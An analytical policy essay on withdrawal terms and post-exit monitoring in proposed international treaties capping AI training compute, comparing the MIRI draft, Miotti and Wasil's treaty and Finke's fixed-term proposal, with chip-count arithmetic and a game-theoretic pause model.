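The most detailed exit terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American research organization that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10²², and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

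Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration but lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT sets the same condition, but this agreement requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During those months, the departing country must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy prohibited systems after it leaves. It must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country into approved custody, or make them permanently inoperable.

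A country can't be allowed to keep its chips when it leaves the agreement, because with even one large data centre intact it could exceed the 10²⁴ limit within a week. On the rough assumption that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses half of that capacity, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the limit, while a data centre with 10,000 would need a little over two days.

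Article XV requires much more than any right of return in nuclear trade. Unlike the American right, which is limited to supplied items and what they produced, Article XV covers equipment that the country built itself, and leaving is enough to trigger it. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a data centre with 10,000 of them holds chips worth about $300 million. The article does not mention compensation. For Taiwan, leaving would also mean giving up the chip plants that much of its economy depends on.

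The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that makes the institute's case to the public, has its own version of the article, *Article XV*, with the same notice period and the same duty to remove or disable chips. In this version, a new international agency oversees the process and approves the custody arrangements, while the paper divides these roles between a technical body and an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China.

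The paper's arrangement could fail if the United States or China were leaving. Inspectors can make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, only if the Executive Council approves it by consensus. A departing country remains a party during its notice period, so it could block a search for chips it had hidden unless the Council could exclude it from the vote.

It is also unclear what happens if the chips are still running after the 12 months. The article does not expressly make departure conditional on certification, so the country would be in breach but might still have left the agreement. Other members could argue that the duty to disable the chips fell due before the exit and so survives it. That argument is stronger here than for future inspections under the NPT, but given the *Rainbow Warrior* ruling, a tribunal might order a remedy other than disabling the chips.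 Drafters could avoid the problem by making withdrawal take effect only on certification, but a country would then need its rivals' approval to leave, which many governments would find hard to accept.

Article XV also does not provide for the end of the whole agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties of unlimited duration can end, citing the INF Treaty. If the members of the proposed agreement jointly ended it, no country would have to disable anything, and the monitoring would stop.

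The drafters considered stronger barriers to exit. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, which would let the other countries shut down the chips of one that left. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them after a withdrawal. The draft requires neither, and Scher and colleagues call the methods they chose minimal.

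One of the drafters has said publicly that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and that the ones it wrote deserve little confidence. The same drafter expects few countries to want to leave, whatever the text says, because outsiders would be denied AI chips or would risk having their AI work disrupted. This deterrent depends on the remaining members staying united and controlling the supply of chips. If the United States or China left, the remaining members would lose much of that control.

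### Protective actions after exit

Under Article XV, a country that leaves remains exposed to "protective actions". Article XII defines these as measures to stop a country from developing or deploying superintelligence, up to cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They require credible evidence and should be a last resort. Outside emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

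These actions can target any country, including one that never joined, so they are not a special penalty for withdrawal. In practice, though, they would extend the ban to former members. A country that had left would have no treaty duty to stay below the training limit, but the remaining members could still attack it for an activity the agreement prohibits.

The legal basis for such an attack is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to when "an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about whether it covers an attack that is merely imminent, and a training run is even further from an armed attack. Members promise not to treat a protective action as aggression, but a country that has left could argue its promise ended with its membership. Even if the promise survived, the Charter takes priority over other treaties, and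 lawyers generally hold that states cannot agree among themselves to set aside its ban on force.

Scher and colleagues could answer that the threat only has to deter, and that states threatened with extinction will act regardless of legal objections. They say they made the threat explicit to help governments understand the consequences and to limit abuse. The threat could plausibly deter a small country with one large data centre, but it is much less likely to deter the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

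The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But as a result of the strikes, the IAEA lost access to most of Iran's programme, and it still cannot verify where the enriched uranium is. Chips are easier to move than a centrifuge plant, so after a strike on a data centre, the attackers might know less about the country's remaining chips than before.

### Miotti and Wasil's treaty

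Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty in 2023 that would also ban the development of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, at least at first, and regulate those above 10²¹. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving six months' notice and stating what the events were. The treaty would require nothing else of a departing country, which could keep its chips and would face no inspections after the six months.

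The draft leaves most of its verification for later. Members would report where their large concentrations of hardware are and promise to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators and an international agency. How long inspections continued would therefore depend on terms that have not yet been written. If the negotiators copied the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspections would end on the day a country left. They could instead give the evaluators a mandate separate from the agreement, as the IAEA has in India.

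### Finke's fixed term and four-month notice

In the July 2026 workshop paper on limits to frontier AI, Finke asks when such limits should end and surveys eight treaties or treaty regimes. Five concern nuclear or biological weapons: START, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The others are the Paris Agreement, the agreements protecting the ozone layer and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None of the eight names a goal that would end the whole treaty once the parties reached it. They mainly set out what happens when a country wants to leave earlier.

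Two of the eight agreements have unusual exit terms. Under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a country must give 12 months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This keeps the obligations in force when the temptation to break them may be greatest, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

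Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train an AI system. At the start, the parties would create an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous changes in society. If the parties had not accepted those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models the agreement on the 1985 ozone convention, whose members agreed to cooperate first and settled on specific cuts later, but would impose the limit from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

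Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, and inspectors could keep checking compliance with each new limit. But if the parties disagreed at the end of the five years and did not extend the agreement, both the limit and its verification would lapse, as START's did in 2009.

A party could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to train a system at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest build of any frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the limit by the time the other country's data centre was ready.

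Finke says this figure assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion and that construction does not get faster. The estimate also rests on a single record, so one quicker project would shorten it. Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three, so the proposed period is slightly longer than the NPT's.

The four months protect the country that leaves, unlike the 12 months in the institute's draft, which protect those that stay. In Finke's scenario, the remaining members would have four months to respond. The departing member already has data centres, so it could pass the old limit within days after that. A period based on the remaining members' needs would depend on how long they take to detect preparations and agree on a response.

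If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. The comparison is weak because that treaty let a country end its obligations after a minimum term. Under the Vienna Convention, an AI agreement with a fixed term and no withdrawal clause would normally bind every member until it expired.

### Disabling, punishment and inspection

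The exit terms differ in what they require before a country leaves and in what they allow others to do afterwards.

| Proposal | Duration | Notice | Before leaving | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months | Help certify inability to build prohibited systems; remove or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | Exposure to protective actions |
| Miotti and Wasil | No end date stated | 6 months | State the extraordinary events | No special terms |
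| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months | No special terms | No special terms |

Disabling chips before exit reduces what the country can do on its first day outside the agreement. It does not stop the country from buying or making new chips later, and its engineers keep their knowledge. The certificate describes the country's position on one date and becomes less informative every month, as the IAEA's count of Iran's centrifuge parts did once monitoring stopped.

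Punishing a country after it leaves is meant to deter it from rebuilding. To punish responsibly, other governments need to know whether the country has rebuilt, and without inspectors they would depend mostly on satellites, intelligence and informants. Under Article X of the institute's draft, members may watch countries outside the agreement and should offer asylum to people who report dangerous AI work. The Executive Council may also ask a country outside the agreement for information. But the ban on hiding activities from other countries' satellites binds only members, so a country could start concealing its data centres as soon as it left.

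Inspections after a country leaves would address that lack of information, but none of the three proposals gives inspectors the right to conduct them. The closest provision is in Article XII, which requires a protective action to stop once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, possibly with safeguards against further research. Someone would have to verify this on the ground, but only after other countries had acted against the target.

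Scher and colleagues cite Iraq as a precedent for protective actions. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

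## Should an agreement to monitor AI compute include a survival clause?

A survival clause like those in nuclear agreements would suit an agreement in which one country sells AI chips to another. It would be less useful to two rivals that agree to limit their own AI training, because neither has supplied the other with anything and each would worry mostly about chips the other acquires after leaving the agreement.

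### Chips, model weights and know-how

Inspectors can count and locate chips, as they can supplied reactors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, which needs no new technology. Or the chips could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where they are, since a quick answer can't have come from far away. The second method reveals less about the site, but each chip is identified by a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

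Inspectors would also have few factories to watch. According to notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Chips differ from reactors mainly in how long they last. The reactors planned for Saudi Arabia have a design life of 60 years, while AI chips last only a few, according to the same notes. A duty to admit inspectors for as long as the supplied chips exist would therefore end soon after a party left the agreement, which makes the duty easier to accept but less useful. But the buyer needs new chips every few years, and the supplier can refuse to sell them if the buyer has expelled the inspectors. This gives a chip supplier more lasting influence than a reactor supplier has, as long as the buyer has no other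 source.

Chipmaking equipment is closer to an enrichment plant, because it can produce chips for many years. The website's notes warn that a country could join a treaty, build up a chip industry with other members' equipment and then withdraw. Drafters could follow the American rule on sensitive nuclear technology and apply the surviving duty to every chip made with supplied equipment.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior, are the counterpart of derived material. They are produced with supplied equipment and may be more dangerous than the equipment. But the nuclear rules for ending obligations on plutonium don't work for weights, because running a model doesn't consume them and a country that sends them abroad can keep a copy. An inspector who watches an official delete a file can't establish that it was the only copy.

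The rule that gives a supplier rights over a share of the plutonium also fails for AI models. If a third of the chips used to train a model were American, drafters would still have to cover all of it or none of it, because every copy contains the whole model.

Obsolescence is probably the closest equivalent to dilution. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the old one achieves little, so an agreement could end the duty at that point.

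While monitoring lasts, Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre, secure enough that no one could copy them out. If the inspectors left for a month, the country could copy the weights to other sites, and returning inspectors would have no reliable way to find the copies. Spent fuel would be easier to find after such a gap because it is heavy, radioactive and hard to move without leaving traces.

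Algorithms and engineers' skills cannot be returned. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that deals to share AI knowledge or chips depend mainly on whether the recipient can credibly show that it won't use them against the supplier. A promise not to misuse a training method or model weights after the agreement ends would be very hard to check, except by monitoring the chips that run them. A survival clause for AI would therefore have to be about chips in practice.

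### Monitoring that could continue after an exit

A departing country can stop some kinds of monitoring simply by refusing entry. Others depend on records or keys that it does not control.

| Method | What remains if the country stops cooperating |
|---|---|
| Chip register | The last declared list, and foreign sellers' records of later sales |
| Site inspection | Nothing |
| Logs of past computing | Copies already held abroad |
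| Chips that need periodic authorisation | Other countries' power to refuse new authorisations, if the lock holds |
| Satellite images | Images of buildings, construction and power supply |

The chip register would go out of date as the country bought, built and scrapped chips. Sellers' records could partly replace it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the draft agreement with the 12-month exit procedure, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter dangerous AI work in countries outside it. This is plausible for a country that imports its chips, but much less so for China, which has its own chip designers and factories.

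Logs are useful because computing takes time, and a data centre can account for that time. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

The institute's draft sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to account for more than 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to over 99 per cent.

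After a country leaves the agreement, preserved logs could still show whether it had broken the rules before leaving. The country would have to store the logs abroad from the start, unlike the camera recordings that Iran kept itself. Companies would resist sending full logs to a foreign archive, but they could deposit cryptographic hashes of them, which reveal nothing by themselves and would expose any later change to the logs.

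Periodic authorisation, usually called offline licensing, doesn't require the departing country to let anyone in. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how it could work using firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A regulator issues a licence, a small file specifying one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run. The regulator signs the file cryptographically so that the chip can verify that it is genuine. The chip counts its cycles and halts when it reaches the limit. A number on each licence prevents the owner from using it twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which the chip can keep running at reduced capacity instead of halting.

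If a foreign body holds the signing key, it can stop issuing licences on the day a country leaves. But the licences already on the chips remain valid, so each should allow only a small amount of computation. If each chip in a data centre with 10,000 H100s held a month's allowance, the country could leave and complete nearly 13 runs of 10²⁴ operations before the chips stopped. Smaller allowances would have to be renewed every day or two, and an interruption in renewals would shut down all computing on the chips, including that of hospitals and banks.

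The lock also has to withstand a government that holds the chips and has no inspectors watching. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware protections as more robust than firmware, but slower to develop and deploy. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They doubt that current chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. If a state's engineers could break the lock in six months, it would give about as much protection as a six-month survival period, except that other countries would not know when the protection had ended.

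Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and finds that company announcements did not always match the activity visible in the images. Satellite images can therefore correct false claims about construction, but they can't show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues consider such unilateral methods of limited use for checking rules on computation. They also assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres, which would be harder to spot.

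### Why compute growth shortens the time to respond

Monitoring helps only if other countries have time to act on the findings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, shows how that time could shrink even while everyone complies.

In the base example, one country is six months ahead of another. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

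Suppose that both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so potential research speed doubles every year. The gap in capability doesn't change during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower could close the gap by secretly resuming research. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the leader can restart immediately, it has that long to discover the secret programme and respond.

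Gan then asks whether both countries would accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each country's result has a value of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month once cheating begins. The chance of at least one finding within a response time of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time ends up in a race, so compliance pays if

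2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The shorter the response time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.

Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives a minimum response time of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that, adequate monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

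| Change to the base example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

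Shared safety research extends the period because it makes cooperation less dangerous, and so more valuable, without making cheating safer. The figure of 31.8 months marks the point where the model stops applying, not a date when cooperation fails. Gan's example is a pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 the leader's planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

Gan presents the dates as illustrations and says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. The mechanism seems sounder than the numbers, but it depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow. The model assumes this growth, but an agreement could limit it. If the stock stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop falling. The blog post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* likewise warns that a pause can leave more computing power in the world as "dry tinder" for a faster and more dangerous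 takeoff later.

Monitoring barely strong enough to deter cheating would catch only about 32 per cent of secret programmes in time. This is enough for a government weighing average gains and losses, but a government that believed one breakout could be fatal would want to catch far more.

The result for similar rivals is the most discouraging for an American–Chinese pact. If the follower has half the leader's computing power and learns nothing from the leader, it must be at least 7.3 months behind for cooperation to be supportable even at the start. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Diffusion of ideas would give the United States more time than it has in the no-learning case, because a follower that depends on the leader's ideas slows down as it catches up, but the margin looks thin.

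Gan does not model an open withdrawal. A country that gives notice tells the others that its commitment is ending, so they don't have to detect that, but it still has the chips it accumulated. On Gan's figures, a follower that left after two years could pass the frozen frontier in less than six months, half the time it would have needed at the start. A clause negotiated at the start of a pause should therefore allow for a faster breakout than was possible when the governments signed.

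### An illustrative timeline

Suppose a country gives notice of withdrawal in month 0 and plans to train a system above the limit in a new data centre. This illustrative timeline uses the notice periods of four and 12 months in the draft proposals, Finke's range of four to 12 months for construction, and three months for training. It assumes that the country complies until its exit takes effect.

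| Notice | Construction | Training starts if building begins at notice | Training starts if building begins at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | Month 4 | Month 8 |
| 4 months | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| 12 months | 4 months | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| 12 months | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 |

A ban on building during the notice period delays training by four to 12 months, as long as some notice periods, but doesn't affect existing data centres. A country that already had one could start training on the day it left, whether in month 4 or month 12. Without a survival clause, inspectors would miss the training run in every case, because they would leave before it started or on the same day.

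A survival clause could keep inspections, but not the training limit, in force for two years after the exit. Inspectors would then stay until month 28 or 36 and see every run in the table from beginning to end. A country that wanted to hide its run could finish the data centre under inspection, use it for ordinary work until the inspectors left, and then start the first unobserved run. Extending the clause to five years would delay that start to month 64 or 72. Whatever the clause's length, a country with the chips ready could start an unobserved run on the day it expires.

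Waiting could also make the hidden run faster. If the country's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, it would have 16 times as much after two years. By the time inspectors left, a run that would have taken three months at the exit would take less than six days, making it easier to complete unnoticed.

The delay can still be valuable. During those two years, the other countries could improve their defences, do more safety research or prepare to resume development. They would also know how many chips the country had when the inspectors left.

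A duty tied to the chips avoids the fixed expiry date, but it doesn't cover chips the country buys after leaving. Suppose the departing country has 100,000 H100s, all subject to continuing inspection, and each year it scraps 20,000 of them and buys 20,000 replacements. Six months after the exit, inspectors can still see 90 per cent of its chips. The other 10,000 are enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. After five years, the country has scrapped all the covered chips.

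Drafters could narrow this gap by copying the nuclear rule that new fuel comes under safeguards when the operator loads it into a safeguarded reactor. New chips would be covered if the country installed them in a covered data centre or connected them to covered chips. The country could still avoid the rule by putting new chips in a separate building and not connecting them to covered chips.

The gap is more serious if a small amount of hidden computing power is dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China place their chips in data centres that both countries can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. But if a country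 had a million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of them, those 15,000 chips could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 37 hours.

These figures are compatible because 10²⁴ is a cautious legal limit, not an estimate of what superintelligence would require. But the figure of a decade depends on the hidden share staying small. In the 100,000-chip example, the uncovered share passes 1.5 per cent within a month of the exit.

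### Arguments for and against monitoring after an exit

The best reason to keep inspecting a country that leaves the agreement is that the remaining countries might otherwise assume it is planning a training run and start racing. A government could leave for unrelated reasons, such as a change of leadership or a dispute over sanctions. If the others can't tell why it left, they may resume development to be safe, and the departing country may then feel obliged to follow. In Gan's terms, both would fall from 2.5 to 1.0, even though neither wanted a race. Inspectors could reassure the others by reporting that the country's large data centres were still doing ordinary work.

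This argument works only if governments believe the inspectors and stay patient while a rival is legally free to start. Some would resume anyway, but accurate information might still stop them from cutting safety work to beat a programme that did not exist.

Compute thresholds can become outdated, a problem that reactor safeguards do not have. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. Baker says a threshold would ideally fall as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new development methods could weaken their draft. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years a run just below 10²⁴ operations would match one that originally took about 3 × 10²⁵.

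Members can revise a threshold together, but a country that has left has no vote and no reason to accept a stricter one. A surviving duty would therefore work better if it covered all use of a listed group of chips, whatever the size of the run. The duty would stay relevant for longer, but inspectors would see more ordinary business.

Secrecy is probably the strongest objection. A spent-fuel pond contains few commercial secrets, while a large data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work. Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security a country loses by being observed. Including that loss could shorten the period of cooperation considerably, since just doubling the cost rules out an agreement from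 the start.

Baker is more optimistic because governments have revealed similarly sensitive information before. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, if engineers first develop methods that protect private data.

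But each superpower received the same kind of information from the other. A country that leaves an AI agreement might have to keep revealing its data centres to governments that no longer reveal theirs. If the agreement also permits attacks on former members, as the institute's draft does, the inspectors' list of sites could help those governments choose targets. Iran raises this objection to IAEA inspections, and it would be at least as reasonable for data centres. A survival clause is hard to combine with a threat of military strikes, because the threat gives the country a strong reason to expel the inspectors.

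Governments may also be reluctant to join. Finke expects their views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in other policy areas, so they will want a realistic way to withdraw. A survival clause that covers only inspections still gives them one, because a country that withdrew could train whatever it liked as long as others could watch. This is easier to accept than a clause that preserves limits on training. Access to chips could also encourage countries that cannot make their own to join.

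### Which design suits which agreement?

The table compares four ways to deal with an exit. They can be combined.

| Design | What other countries know after the exit | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survival | What satellites, intelligence and sellers' records reveal | Inspections end when the limits do | A modest first agreement whose members would reject anything more |
| Inspections for a fixed period | What the country's declared chips are doing, until the end date | The country can wait | A pact between rivals |
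| Inspections tied to supplied chips | What those chips are doing, until the country retires them | Later chips are not covered | A sale from supplier to recipient |
| Disabling chips before exit | That the declared chips were unusable on the exit date | It requires the most cooperation when relations are probably worst | A coalition dealing with a member that depends on imports |

For a sale, the duty tied to the chips is the best choice, because the supplier can set conditions before shipping and refuse to supply replacements later. Harack and colleagues consider chip transfers verifiable today, if the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. The agreement should list the chips by serial number and also cover any hardware connected to them. Inspections of each chip should end when inspectors have confirmed that it was destroyed or transferred to another monitored site. The guarantee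 should come from the recipient's government, which the American chip rules of November 2026 do not require.

The supplier could also install a lock before delivery that stops the chips when their licensed allowance of use runs out. If the recipient expelled the inspectors, the supplier could withhold new licences and would not have to collect the chips. The agreement should state when the supplier may withhold licences. Otherwise a recipient could fear losing its computing power as India lost its fuel for Tarapur, even over an unrelated trade dispute, and would have good reason to look for another seller.

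For a pact between rivals, inspections for a fixed period are more realistic than the other lasting duties. They should be reciprocal, so that each side keeps its access only while it admits the other's inspectors. In the timeline, the slowest new data centre takes 12 months to build after the exit and training takes another three, so inspections lasting at least 15 months would cover the first run. Two years would allow for some delays. The clause would need to cover chips that either side acquires during that period and, if possible, the factories that make them.

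A survival clause would spare the two sides the kind of last-minute talks that failed when START expired, but neither could force the other to let inspectors in. The remaining countries would therefore still need to be able to resume their own AI development quickly.

Disabling chips before exit would protect rivals better if it happened, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to destroy its largest data centres at the other's request. The governments could instead install locks at the beginning, with each side holding keys to the other's hardware. Finke discusses this arrangement as the more favourable case but does not assume it will exist. The locks would work without the departing country's cooperation, at least until its engineers broke them. While they worked, each side would have to trust the other not to shut down its economy during an unrelated crisis.

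A related proposal in Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds this unrealistic because the scenario ignores the host countries' own interests. They would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. After a withdrawal, a host might also refuse to shut down a data centre that had become important to its economy.
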